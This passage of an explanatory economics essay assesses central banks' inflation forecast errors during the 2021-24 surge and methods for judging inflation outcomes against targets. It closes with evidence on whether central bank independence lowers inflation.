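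*The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic, 2025) examines the forecasts of December 2021, which were 8 points too low by the end of 2022. It attributes about 70% of the inflation error, which would be 5.6 points, to unexpected energy and food prices. This share is not directly comparable with the earlier three quarters, which covered assumptions of every kind and an earlier period. The paper also finds that the model underestimated second-round effects and the links between wages and prices, the same weakness that Bank of England staff suspect in their own forecasts.

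### The Federal Reserve

Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), of the Fed's staff, took a more historical approach in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff’s Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*. They went through the Tealbooks in order, recording what the staff knew at each date and how they interpreted it. They wrote the paper as background for the committee's 2025 review of its strategy. It includes figures that the public would normally see only after five years.

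Before the pandemic, staff thought about core inflation with this equation:

πₜ = απₜ₋₁ + β(Uₜ − U*ₜ) + Zₜ + (1 − α)π*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

U is unemployment and U* is its normal rate. Z measures changes in import and energy prices, ε covers one-off movements, and π* is the long-run trend of inflation. Staff thought people's long-run expectations kept this trend steady. The coefficient β is negative because low unemployment raises inflation, but staff had concluded from the calm decades before 2020 that the effect was small.

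In an invented example, α is 0.5, β is −0.1, the trend is 1.75% and unemployment is two percentage points below normal. If nothing else changes, inflation settles at 1.75 + 0.2/0.5, or 2.15%, so even an exceptionally tight labour market adds only 0.4 percentage points.

The actual forecast of March 2021 looked much like this. Staff expected unemployment to fall below 3% by the end of 2022, yet they forecast core inflation of 2.2% in 2021 and around 2% for the next two years. They made only modest allowances for supply bottlenecks and for the chance that very low unemployment would raise inflation more than usual, because they had almost no experience of such an economy.

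By July staff had raised their forecast for the end of 2021 to 3.1%. Vehicles and travel accounted for more than 70% of that spring's acceleration in prices, and staff reasonably took a shortage of microchips and a rebound in air fares to be temporary. Monthly inflation halved over the summer, which seemed to prove them right. In October they raised the forecast to 4.0%, still thinking the worst was over. Inflation picked up again in the autumn and spread to more goods and services, and at the committee's December meeting a staff briefing called it "high, broad, and stubborn". Core inflation for 2021 was 4.6% on the figures available in January. Staff continued to underestimate inflation until late 2022.

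Peneva and colleagues conclude that inflation rose mainly because supply recovered slowly while demand recovered fast and was especially strong in some sectors, but they say it remains quite uncertain how much each force contributed. The energy shock of 2022 doesn't explain the American error for 2021, because core inflation excludes energy bills and the year had ended before Russia invaded Ukraine. Staff were right on the important point that long-run inflation expectations would stay close to the Fed's target.

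### Marking with the answer key

Taylor objects to blaming forecasters for not knowing what nobody knew, which he compares to grading students with "last week's answer key". He argues that the Bank would have predicted much of the inflation of 2022–24 if it had known future oil and gas prices and the other global factors. Outside forecasters made errors of similar size, and Bernanke's 2024 review found that accuracy had worsened about as much at other major central banks. Because the error was nearly universal, it does not point to a fault specific to the Bank.

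The defence holds for the price of gas. But rerunning the forecasts with actual gas prices removes only that source of error, and much of the rest of the two-year-ahead forecasts was wrong too. Taylor's claim fits the peak of 2022 much better than the two years after it.

Even an error that every forecaster made may have been avoidable, because they may all have made the same mistake. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, argues that this happened in 2021. American consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9% that year, while a standard equation that he estimated on monthly data from 1960 to 2020 predicts about 3.5%. Of the 732 months in that sample, only 96 fall in 1973–80, the years of the great oil shocks. As a rough illustration, if inflation averaged 9% in those months and 3% in the others, the average over the whole sample would be 3.8%. An equation that gives every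 month equal weight will therefore predict inflation close to that of the calm years.

Stevanović tried giving the 1970s more weight. He took the errors that this kind of equation would have made over the twelve months from February 1978, when inflation was also climbing from a moderate rate, and added them to the forecast for 2021, which gave 6.8%. Estimating the equation on 1973–80 alone also closed much of the gap. He says the parallel was visible by December 2020 in rising oil prices, strained supply chains and loose policy, and that he made such forecasts in May 2021.

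Older Americans may have drawn the same parallel from memory. In February 2021 the typical respondent over 60 in the New York Fed's consumer survey expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, compared with 3.0% among those under 40. By the middle of the year the older group expected almost 6%. But older respondents had also expected about half a point more inflation than younger ones when inflation was low, so their higher forecasts in 2021 were partly habit.

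The evidence that officials should have thought of the 1970s is weaker than the accuracy of these forecasts suggests. Stevanović measures the strain on supply chains with an index that the New York Fed first published in January 2022, although much of the underlying data on shipping costs and deliveries was available earlier. Choosing the right historical parallel is also far easier once the outcome is known. The Fed's staff had reasons to doubt the parallel with the 1970s. Since the 1980s they had found it hard to detect any effect of food and energy shocks on core inflation, and the Japanese earthquake of 2011, which disrupted supply chains worldwide, had raised American inflation only slightly and briefly. A forecaster who invoked the 1970s whenever oil prices jumped would have raised many false alarms in those decades, and these have to be weighed against the success in 2021.

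### The warning from money growth

Another group of critics says that central banks ignored money. The American money stock, counting cash, bank deposits and similar assets, grew by about a quarter in 2020, and a few economists, the British monetarist Tim Congdon among them, warned that high inflation would follow. Their reasoning starts from an identity:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is how many times a year people spend it, P is the price level and Y is real output. If money grows by 25% while V stays the same and output can grow by only 5%, prices must rise by about 19%. The Fed staff's equation for core inflation has no term for money, so a jump in the amount of money could affect their forecast only indirectly.

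The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes V stays the same. Prices rose by far less than it implies because people held on to much of the new money. Central banks had also created money on a large scale after the financial crisis of 2008, by buying bonds, and the high inflation that some critics predicted never arrived. Monetarists reply that much of that money stayed inside the banking system as reserves, while households and firms received a great deal of the money created in 2020. That distinction is sensible, but it means that somebody has to judge which kind of money matters instead of relying on the overall growth rate.

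In *Deep-π* (2026), Carlos Montes-Galdón, an economist at the ECB, offers a more systematic test. He uses a neural network, a flexible statistical method, to estimate the trend of American inflation from 122 economic indicators. He then divides each change in the trend among groups of indicators by adding the groups in every possible order and averaging each group's effect.

One version of Montes-Galdón's model attributes 2.3 points of the rise in trend inflation by March 2021 to money and credit, and about 2.9 points for the rest of the year. In the other version, employment contributed much more. The two versions forecast about equally well, so the data do not show which is right. In both, money and credit later helped to bring the trend down. But they contributed less than one point to the rise of about ten points in the 1970s, and less than one point to the similar fall in the early 1980s.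 Montes-Galdón warns that these statistical attributions do not establish causes. On his evidence, money growth was informative after the pandemic but much less so in the 1970s and early 1980s, the two episodes that monetarists might most expect it to explain.

The model would have forecast the rise better than professional forecasters did. Early in 2021, it would have predicted inflation of nearly 4% over the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.2%, and actual inflation was 7.3%. By the third quarter, the model's two versions would have predicted 7.5% and 6.8%, while the professionals still expected 2.8%. Actual inflation was 8.1%. The table shows the root mean square error (RMSE) of forecasts for the following twelve months, in percentage points.

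| | Rise, early 2021 to spring 2022 | Fall, mid-2022 to late 2023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |
| Neural network, first version | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Neural network, second version | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| Autoregression | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |

Nobody had this model in 2021, because Montes-Galdón built it afterwards. He let it use data only up to each forecast date, but he took those data from the revised figures of September 2026. Its early warning also depends on how he chose to treat the most recent months. With the alternative he considered, the trend would have risen later in 2021 and stayed high for longer in 2022.

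The autoregression is stronger evidence against the experts. Economists had known the method for decades, and while inflation was rising, its typical error was little more than half that of the professionals, who saw the same monthly figures but largely dismissed the increases as temporary. When inflation fell, their belief that it would return to normal helped them, and their errors were less than a third of the autoregression's.

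### What would earlier rate rises have achieved?

A bad forecast does not by itself mean that the committee set the wrong interest rate, because it might have set the same rate with an accurate one. Even if the Bank of England had known in August 2021 exactly what gas would cost, raising interest rates would not have made gas cheaper. Higher rates could have held down total inflation only by pushing other prices and wages down far enough to offset the rise in energy bills. In the opening section's invented example, holding inflation at target through a supply shock doubled the fall in output.

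The lag also limited what the Bank could have done. To make much difference to inflation at the end of 2022, it would have had to raise interest rates between late 2020 and late 2021. It first raised them in December 2021. For much of the preceding year, the pandemic was still disrupting the British economy, and the Bank forecast that inflation would return to target with hardly any increase in rates, so anyone who believed the forecast had little reason to act. Raising rates earlier could have done more to reduce the pay growth and persistent inflation of 2023 and 2024, where the Bank's forecasting error probably did the most harm.

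Published estimates for the United States suggest a larger role for policy. Stevanović cites Giannone and Primiceri's estimate that the Fed's loose policy added roughly 3 percentage points to peak inflation, and reports that two other studies found similar amounts. American inflation peaked at about 9% in the summer of 2022, so by this estimate it would have peaked near 6% under a neutral policy, still three times the target.

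Stevanović also ran his own simulation, using a small model of output and prices estimated on pre-pandemic data. When he removes the unexpected strength of demand in the last three quarters of 2021, inflation peaks about 2.5 percentage points lower. This doesn't quite show what earlier rate rises would have done. Demand was strong partly because of heavy government spending, including the American Rescue Plan of March 2021, and the model removes the extra demand at once, while rate rises take time to work. To offset it in the spring of 2021, the Fed would have had to raise interest rates during 2020, when millions of Americans had just lost their jobs.

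For the euro area, Angelini and colleagues estimate that monetary policy kept inflation from rising by up to 2 more percentage points in a worst-case scenario. This estimate covers the tightening the ECB carried out, so it doesn't directly measure what an earlier start would have achieved. They also found that tighter financial conditions reduced output in 2023 but had little immediate effect on inflation. An earlier start would probably also have reduced output before it reduced inflation.

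Taylor's objection applies to these simulations too, because they show what would have been better for someone who knew how events would turn out. It is fairer to judge the committees by how they responded once their own forecasts had changed. By December 2021 the Fed's staff were calling inflation stubborn, and the committee first raised its interest rate in March 2022. Staff still expected inflation to ease as shortages ended, which partly excuses the wait. But a committee that has just been surprised several times in the same direction has good reason, even without hindsight, to doubt the next reassuring forecast.

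## Judging inflation outcomes against the target

Governments made central banks independent to get low and steady inflation, and an accurate forecast of high inflation would be little comfort to them. Coroneo describes the Bank of England's forecasts as tools, since its job is to manage the risks of inflation. An evaluator therefore also has to compare inflation with the target. An identity connects this comparison with the forecast error:

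outturn − target = (outturn − forecast) + (forecast − target)

The first bracket is the forecast error, and the second is the miss that the forecaster expected. In August 2022 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 9.5% a year later, and it turned out to be 6.7%. The miss of 4.7 points above the 2% target was the sum of a forecast error of −2.8 points and an expected miss of 7.5 points. The committee could do little about the expected miss in so short a time. Interest rates have more effect two or three years ahead, and the Bank's forecasts for that period stay close to 2%. The second bracket is then close to zero, so almost all of any miss is forecast error.

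### Average, distance and months outside a band

Average inflation shows whether prices have risen too fast or too slowly overall. The average distance from target treats misses above and below the target alike, so years of high and low inflation don't cancel out. The number of months outside a band, here 1% to 3%, shows how often inflation missed the target by a larger amount. In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point.

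The table applies these measures to recent twelve-month inflation rates. The British rates come from the national statistics office, ONS (2026). The euro area rates come from *Harmonized Index of Consumer Prices* (2026) and the United States rates from *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), both in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| | Months | Average inflation | Average distance from 2% | Months outside 1–3% |
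|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2025 to October 2026 | 3.1% | 1.1 points | 6 of 12 |
| Euro area | August to December 2025 | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 0 of 5 |
| US | September 2025 to January 2026 | 2.8% | 0.8 points | 0 of 5 |

American inflation never left the band but was well above 2% in every month, which counting only the months outside the band would miss. The periods also differ, and only the British one includes the 2026 energy shock. In the last three months of 2025, before that shock, inflation averaged 3.4% in Britain, 2.8% in the United States and 2.0% in the euro area.

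The British misses look less constant over a longer period. Tools Codex's *UK Inflation rate right now* (2026), an automated tally of the official figures, counts 81 months with inflation above 2% in the ten years to April 2026, including 23 above 5%. Inflation was at or below 2% in the other 39 months.

### How the starting date changes the verdict

In May 2022, the Economics Observatory (2022) noted that inflation had averaged 2% over the Bank of England's 25 years of independence, and called this a successful record. But the British price index rose from an average of 100 in 2015 to 144.9 in October 2026, or about 3.3% a year.

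The next table divides the record further. The first figure is the Economics Observatory's average, and the rest are compound rates calculated from official price indices.

| | Period | Average yearly rise in prices |
|---|---|---|
| UK | May 1997 to May 2022 | 2.0% |
| UK | Mid-2015 to late 2021 | 2.1% |
| UK | Late 2021 to October 2026 | About 5% |
| Euro area | 1996 to 2005 | 1.9% |
| Euro area | 2005 to 2015 | About 1.6% |
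| Euro area | 2015 to December 2025 | 2.5% |
| US | 2012 to 2017 | About 1.2% |
| US | 2017 to 2019 | 1.7% |
| US | 2019 to 2023 | 3.8% |

How close the Fed came to its 2% target depends on the starting year. Measured from 2019, inflation was almost twice the target. But the Fed announced the target in January 2012, and from 2012 to 2023 American prices rose by about 2.2% a year, because low inflation in the 2010s offset most of the later surge. Euro-area prices rose by about 2% a year over the whole three decades, which looks like complete success, but inflation was 0.2% in 2015 and 8.4% in 2022. Measuring the average distance from target instead would count both years as misses.

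How seriously to take the years below target depends on what the central bank had promised. Until 2021 the ECB aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%". An average of 1.9% fits that description, but the rates of 2014 to 2016, all below 0.5%, do not. Central banks can argue that interest rates were already near zero, so they had less room to raise inflation than they later had to lower it. That excuses some of the shortfall, but it still belongs in the record, because inflation of 0.2% misses a 2% target by as much as 3.8% does, and when inflation stays too low, a bolder policy could usually have created more jobs.

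The fairest starting date is a year or two after the target took effect, since interest rates take that long to affect inflation. By this standard, even the comparison with 1997 is slightly wrong, because until December 2003 the British government's target was 2.5% on the retail price index, which usually rises faster than the index used today. An evaluator judging particular people should start a year or two after they took office, because they inherit the inflation that their predecessors' decisions caused.

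Average inflation since some past date measures what the public has lived through better than it measures how well a central bank has followed its mandate. If British prices had risen by exactly 2% a year since mid-2015, they would now be about 14% lower than they are. Households feel that loss if their pay has not kept up. But as Taylor points out, the Bank of England has a target for inflation, not for the level of prices. After a surge, its committee must return inflation to 2% but does not have to push prices back down. The Fed was a partial exception between 2020 and 2025, when its strategy called for inflation moderately above 2% after a long spell below it.

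### When a good warning looks like an error

Neither score is easy to interpret when the forecaster's employer can change the outcome. Suppose that inflation two years from now follows this equation:

π = 2 + a·x − b·r + e

Here x is a pressure the committee can already see, such as unusually strong demand. The policy response, r, is how many points the committee raises its interest rate above the level that would neither raise nor lower inflation. The shock, e, is unforeseeable and averages zero.

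With a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and x = 2, inflation will be 3.2% on average if the committee does nothing, and its staff forecast this. The committee then raises the rate by 3 points, which lowers inflation by 1.2 points to 2%. An evaluator who compares the staff's forecast with actual inflation records an error of −1.2 points, the same as if the staff had warned of a danger that didn't exist.

The rise of 3 points comes from setting r = (a/b)x, which cancels the pressure. The table shows what happens if the committee chooses a smaller or larger rise.

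| Committee's response | Rise in interest rate when x = 2 | Average inflation when x = 2 | Extra inflation for each unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.2% | a = 0.6 |
| Half | 1.5 points | 2.6% | a/2 = 0.3 |
| Full | 3 points | 2.0% | 0 |
| One and a half times full | 4.5 points | 1.4% | −a/2 = −0.3 |

With a full response, inflation equals 2 + e whatever the value of x. The best two-year-ahead forecast by someone who knows the committee's plans is therefore always 2%. Inflation is also uncorrelated with the interest rate, even though the interest rate keeps it at 2%. A researcher who looked only at the figures could conclude that the central bank had no influence on inflation.

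Outsiders have a harder job because they have to guess both r and the economic pressures. Coroneo cites work by Guisinger and colleagues that attributes the Fed's former forecasting advantage to this difference.

### Are the Fed's longer projections empty?

Steil and Schuster (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, observe in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that the Fed rate-setting committee's median projections for inflation two and three years ahead are almost exactly 2% every time. They conclude that these projections reflect where officials want inflation to go, and contain almost no information about where it is likely to be.

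The observation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Each member's projection assumes the policy that member thinks appropriate. A member who thinks the Fed can and should reach its target in two years ought therefore to project 2% inflation for that date, whether the economy is booming or in recession. A member who projected 3% would be admitting either that the interest rate they recommended was too low or that the Fed should take longer to reach its target.

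The useful information is then in the interest rates that members assume. In the invented example, the inflation forecast is always 2%, but the interest rate rises by 1.5 points for each unit of x, so anyone who knows a and b can work out how much pressure the committee sees. Steil supports the Fed chair's plan to end forward guidance, which may well mean withdrawing those interest rate projections. Without them, an inflation projection of 2% would tell the public very little.

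The criticism is stronger if members forecast 2% while planning a response that will not achieve it. The committee that responds by half should expect 2.6% whenever x is 2, so if it publishes 2%, its forecast will be 0.6 points too low on average. Forecasts stay flat at 2% in both cases, so an evaluator has to examine the errors. In the United States, errors have stayed in the same direction for long periods. Inflation averaged 1.7% between 2017 and 2019, when projections of 2% made two years earlier were mostly too high. Inflation was still 2.7% to 2.9% between September 2025 and January 2026, so projections of about 2% made for that period in 2022 or 2023 were too low by roughly 0.8 points.

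These runs are grounds for suspicion, but they are only a few independent episodes, each with its own shocks. Steil and Schuster chart the projections but do not test whether the errors were predictable. They also say that the committee forecasts systematically worse than the private sector, but the Chicago Fed's comparison with two surveys of professional forecasters does not support that.

Their last complaint is harder to answer. A projection that always returns to 2% does not show how members would choose if stable prices and maximum employment conflicted. A member who would accept 2.5% inflation for three years to save jobs should be willing to write that down.

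### Forecasts that lean towards the target

Inflation forecasts for the next few months are a better test of a central bank's forecasting than longer-range forecasts, because a change in interest rates would not have time to affect inflation. The bank can't justify a short-range forecast of 2% by saying that its policy will bring inflation to that level.

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, ran such a test on half-yearly forecasts from 1999 to 2024. The standard test for bias found nothing. Three quarters ahead, the average error was −0.3 points, which could easily have arisen by chance. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the authors split the forecasts according to whether inflation was above or below the target when the bank made them:

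error = α·d + δ·(1 − d) + v

The variable d is 1 if inflation was at or below target and 0 if it was above. The average error is α in the first case and δ in the second, and v is the rest of each error. A bank whose forecasts lean towards the target has a negative α, because it expects low inflation to rise faster than it does, and a positive δ, because it expects high inflation to fall faster than it does.

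Three quarters ahead, both estimates had those signs, and if the forecasts were unbiased, each would arise by chance only 2% or 3% of the time. The result for one quarter ahead was similar. At two quarters the bias was significant only when inflation was low, and at four quarters it was not significant, which is odd if the target pulls forecasts more strongly at longer horizons. The sample is small. The test at three quarters uses 25 forecasts, ten of them from times of high inflation. Most of the evidence comes from periods of low inflation in 2013–16 and 2019–20 and high inflation in 2021–22.

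Seong and Lee then corrected each forecast using the bank's own past errors. A simple correction, which assumes that part of the last error will persist, consistently made the forecasts more accurate. This is better evidence of a fault than the significance tests, because the bank could have made the correction itself. Its unemployment forecasts showed little bias of any kind, so a general weakness in forecasting is not an obvious explanation.

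The same pattern appears at larger central banks. According to Seong and Lee, Granziera and colleagues found that the ECB predicted too much inflation when inflation was low and too little when it was high. The ECB had no exact target for most of the period, so they estimated the dividing line between low and high inflation from the data, at 1.8%. Argiri and colleagues compared forecasts by the ECB, the Bank of England and the Fed with both the target and the inflation that followed, and found that the target mainly explained the medium-term forecasts. This second result is weaker evidence of bias because, as the equation above shows, a two-year forecast that follows the target may correctly predict that policy will succeed.

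Officials may deliberately bias their inflation forecasts towards the target to restrain wage and price rises. But a committee that relies on such a forecast when it sets interest rates will respond too weakly, and the public will learn to discount its forecasts.

### Testing whether the bank aimed at its target

The most direct way to check whether a central bank is aiming at its inflation target is to see whether its misses were predictable. Rowe and Yetman (2001), in *Identifying A Policymaker's Target*, compare this to checking where the bullets land. Economists usually study how a bank sets interest rates, which is like looking at where the gun is pointing. If a bank aims at 2% and its interest rate takes eight quarters to affect inflation, then nothing it knew eight quarters earlier should help predict whether inflation will be above or below 2%. If the bank had known of something that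 would push inflation up, it would have raised the rate to offset it.

In the invented example, regressing inflation on x gives a slope of zero if the bank responded fully, a/2 if it responded by half, and a negative slope if it overreacted. The evaluator needs only a list of things the bank knew at the time, not its forecasts or model.

Rowe and Yetman applied the test to the Bank of Canada, which announced an inflation target jointly with the government in February 1991. For each quarter, they used 20 earlier figures for core inflation, economic growth, money growth and a short-term interest rate. From late 1992 to early 2001, these figures did not significantly predict deviations from the announced target, and an equally strong pattern would arise by chance about half the time. A constant target of 2% over the whole period from 1971 failed the test.

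Rowe and Yetman also estimated the target from the data. The best fit was 8.1% until the early 1980s, 4.1% until early 1991 and 1.6% after that. The estimated date of the last change is within two quarters of the announcement, and they conclude that the bank did what it said it would do.

The evidence for a change in 1991 is good, but the test is weaker evidence that the bank was aiming at its announced target. It covers only 34 quarters, or about four separate eight-quarter periods, and with 20 predictors it could easily miss a real fault. The best-fitting figure of 1.6% has a standard error of only 0.09, so inflation ran clearly below the 2% at the centre of the target range. The bank also passes for 1971–82 with a target of 8.1%, although nobody in Canada had asked it to aim for that rate. Misses can be unpredictable even around a bad average, so an evaluator should always report the average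 alongside this test.

A bank may fail the test for reasons other than its aim. The test assumes that the bank understood the economy, used its information well and needed the stated number of quarters to affect inflation. If the evaluator assumes too short a lag, the bank is blamed for pressures it could not have offset in time, while assuming too long a lag makes the test too easy to pass. Rowe and Yetman also could not determine from the figures what the bank they studied was aiming at. Over the full sample, some hypotheses in which it targeted economic output also passed the test, which they took as a sign that it cared about output to some degree.

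### When missing the target is right

Suppose x in the equation is a rise in the price of imported gas. Holding total inflation at 2% would then put people out of work, which is why the best banker in the opening section's invented example let inflation rise for a time. Because such a banker responds only partly to x, x and inflation remain correlated, and the banker fails the Rowe–Yetman test despite doing the job well.

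Strong demand is different because it raises output and inflation together. A higher interest rate brings both back towards normal, so the committee has little reason to respond only partially. An evaluator can therefore test the two kinds of pressure separately. The bank probably responded too weakly if its misses were predictable from low unemployment or rapid lending, but it may have made a sensible choice if they were predictable only from energy prices and faded within two or three years.

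British governments have written this exception into the Bank of England's remit, which since 2013 has explicitly described the trade-off between returning inflation to target quickly and keeping output stable. Taylor illustrates the trade-off with a simulation of the years after 2020. He imagines a policymaker who knows every coming shock, including the war in Ukraine, and cares only about inflation. This policymaker raises the Bank's interest rate to more than 10% in 2023, compared with an actual peak of 5.25%, and causes a recession that is as deep as the one after the 2008 financial crisis and lasts longer. Inflation still peaks above 7%, returns to target barely sooner than it actually did, and then stays mostly below it.

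Taylor concludes that the policy the committee followed was right in hindsight. The simulation supports only the weaker claim that trying to hit the target regardless of the consequences would have been much worse. It relies on one model and a policymaker with extreme preferences, and Taylor accepts that some people would prefer a path between the two. He also notes that the committee kept rates lower because it expected a deep slump, not because it had decided to tolerate the energy shock. On his account, then, a mistaken forecast was part of the reason it reached a good policy.

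A central bank can blame almost any miss on a supply shock unless someone limits how long that excuse lasts. City AM's *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, a newspaper column, argues that inflation is on course to exceed the target for eight years, which is too long to count as the "medium term" in which the Bank is supposed to reach it. The column overlooks the middle of 2024, when inflation was back at 2.0%. But inflation rose again to well over 3% in 2025, and a second overshoot is harder to attribute to bad luck.

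Core inflation, which in Britain excludes energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, is a partial check on whether energy prices caused a miss. In October 2026 motor fuel cost 33.2% more than a year earlier, and total inflation was 3.6%. Core inflation was 2.8%, so it exceeded the 2% target by half as much. Energy may explain part of that excess too, because more expensive diesel raises the cost of delivering other goods. The core figure doesn't separate this effect from persistent inflation that the Bank should have prevented.

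A slow return to target is easier to judge if officials say beforehand when inflation will get there. In January 2026 Taylor expected inflation to reach the target by mid-year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England's Taylor says rates set to fall further* (2026). Inflation was 2.6% in June and then rose every month to October. The war in the Middle East had intervened, so one missed date is weak evidence against him or the committee. If the date kept slipping in years without a new shock, the trade-off with output would no longer explain the delay.

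## Testing whether independence itself lowers inflation

A central bank's record doesn't show what elected politicians would have done with the same power in the same years. If inflation averaged 3% under an independent central bank, the bank deserves credit only if politicians would have let inflation go higher. To estimate what would have happened, researchers have compared countries with more and less independent banks, compared the same country before and after a reform, and studied episodes when a president or prime minister forced a central bank to give way.

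### Turning a law into a number

Most researchers measure independence by scoring the central bank's law. Alex Cukierman and two colleagues built the best-known index, which scores sixteen features of the law in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. Limits on lending to the government make up 50% of the score, the rules for appointing and dismissing the governor 20%, and the bank's control over policy and its stated objectives 15% each, according to *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008). A newer index by Davide Romelli scores 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 on 42 criteria.

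Suppose a central bank law earns full marks on everything except its rules for the governor, whom the president can appoint and dismiss at will. The bank still scores at least 0.8 out of 1 on Cukierman's weights, although its governor may not dare to raise interest rates before an election.

Experts also read the same law differently. Gabriel Mangano compared Cukierman's index with a rival one for 17 countries. Nearly a third of the scores on their nine shared criteria depended on how the researcher interpreted the law. In almost 60% of the countries, the two indices differed on whether the central bank could legally buy debt directly from the government.

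A central bank's legal independence may also differ from its independence in practice. Zimbabwe's law of 1995 gave its central bank a separate budget and made low inflation its only objective, but the country later had hyperinflation. Australia's central bank was independent in practice before any law said so. Some researchers therefore count how often governors lose their jobs. Cukierman found that frequent turnover went with high inflation in developing countries but not in rich ones, while higher scores on the legal index went with lower inflation only in rich ones. But turnover is an ambiguous measure, because governments may dismiss governors when inflation is high, and a governor who always obeys can stay for decades.

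### The correlation of 1993

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) did more than any other study to popularise the case for independence. Alesina and Summers compared average inflation in sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. Across all sixteen countries, the correlation between independence and lower inflation was close to perfect. They found little sign that independence affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without slowing growth or raising unemployment.

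Sixteen countries are a small sample, and the period covers two monetary systems. Until the early 1970s most of these countries tied their currencies to the dollar, which left their central banks little freedom regardless of their legal independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists the combination of the two systems among the weaknesses of the early studies.

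Averages over three decades can also hide the output lost in bringing inflation down. In the discussion of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, Benjamin Friedman pointed out that countries with more independent banks tend to lose more output for each point by which they reduce inflation. Debelle and Fischer's comparison of Germany with the United States is one example where credibility did not keep that loss down. Friedman suspected that some third factor causes both independence and low inflation. Another possible explanation is that people sign longer contracts where inflation is low, so prices respond more slowly when the bank tightens. His evidence therefore counts more against the credibility explanation than against the claim that independence lowers inflation.

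### Do countries that dislike inflation choose independence?

Adam Posen argued in 1995 that a third factor, a politically strong financial sector, secures both an independent central bank and low inflation. Banks and other lenders oppose inflation because it erodes the value of what borrowers owe them. In his data, independence predicted little about inflation once he had accounted for the financial sector's opposition to inflation. The Congressional Research Service similarly calls independence the "proximate" reason for low inflation, not the ultimate one.

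If Posen is right, a country whose powerful groups tolerate inflation will gain little by copying the German law. Even then, a country that dislikes inflation may still need an independent bank to escape the inflation bias.

Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) tested other explanations for low inflation by comparing countries while holding constant factors such as openness to trade and government deficits. Acemoglu and colleagues report that legal independence was then no longer linked to lower inflation. Openness could matter because surprise inflation weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive, so a government gains less from it where people import a lot. Controlling for deficits is questionable, however, because a government that cannot borrow from its central bank has more reason to limit its deficit. Holding deficits constant may therefore remove part of the effect of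 independence.

Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled the results of 59 studies. Journals tend to prefer striking findings, so small studies that find no effect may never be published, and the published ones will exaggerate the effect. Klomp and de Haan found signs of this bias, but after correcting for it they still found a real association between independence and lower inflation. Their method cannot remove a fault that most of the studies share, such as failing to account for a public's dislike of inflation. In separate work on more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005, they allowed the effect to differ between countries and found it statistically significant in only a minority.

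### Following countries through a reform

Comparing a country with itself before and after a reform removes its lasting characteristics, including a long-standing dislike of inflation. Acemoglu and colleagues did this for 52 countries from 1972 to 2005. They also had a theory of where reform should work. In their model, a lobby that profits from inflation pays a politician to create it, and the resulting rate is

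π = (1/β) × [α − (λη + ρ)/(1 − λ)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here α is the lobby's gain from the first bit of inflation, β is how fast that gain shrinks as inflation rises, and η is the harm to the public. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how far courts, parliament and voters make the politician serve the public. A reform adds ρ, the extra difficulty of creating inflation. The table uses invented values of α = 10, β = 1, η = 5 and ρ = 2.

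| Constraints on the politician (λ) | Inflation before reform | Inflation after reform | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Medium (0.5) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Strong (0.8) | 0% | 0% | None |

Reform should lower inflation most where politicians are moderately constrained, because unconstrained politicians evade the reform and strongly constrained ones were not already creating inflation. David Romer replied that small changes to the model remove this pattern, so the prediction needs support from the data.

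To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues gave each country a 0 before its first major reform and a 1 afterwards. They allowed for each country's usual inflation and for worldwide changes in inflation each year. To stop a few hyperinflations from dominating the results, they converted inflation into inflation/(1 + inflation), which turns 10% into 0.09 and 1,000% into 0.91. These are their simplest estimates for the 40 countries that reformed.

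| Constraints on politicians | Change after reform | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 countries | −0.063 | 0.030 |
| Weak | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Medium | −0.097 | 0.041 |
| Strong | −0.004 | 0.021 |

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that, at the sample's average inflation of 58%, the medium estimate implies a fall of 24 percentage points. At the median inflation of 8%, it implies a fall of 11 points, which would mean falling prices. The estimate therefore cannot describe a typical country, and very high inflation in a few countries must account for much of it.

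Romer's reading of the country charts supports this. Only six of the 40 reforming countries had clearly lower inflation than its earlier behaviour suggested: Argentina, Mongolia, Nicaragua, Peru, Turkey and Uruguay. All six are in the medium group, which contains slightly more than half of the reformers. If reform worked equally well everywhere, the chance of all six being in that group would be about 2%.

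But the groups are based on each country's average score for constraints from 1972 to 2004, which can be far from its score when it reformed. Romer notes that Mongolia, Turkey and Uruguay had reached the highest possible score at least three years before their reforms, while Peru's score was very low. If the countries were grouped by their scores around the time of reform, four of the six successes would leave the medium group. Alesina, commenting on the same paper, found that the medium-group results for the full sample lost significance when he dropped only Argentina. When he moved some countries from the medium to the weak group, the effect appeared in the weak group instead. The evidence that reform can accompany a large fall in inflation is therefore stronger than the evidence that reform works only under medium constraints.

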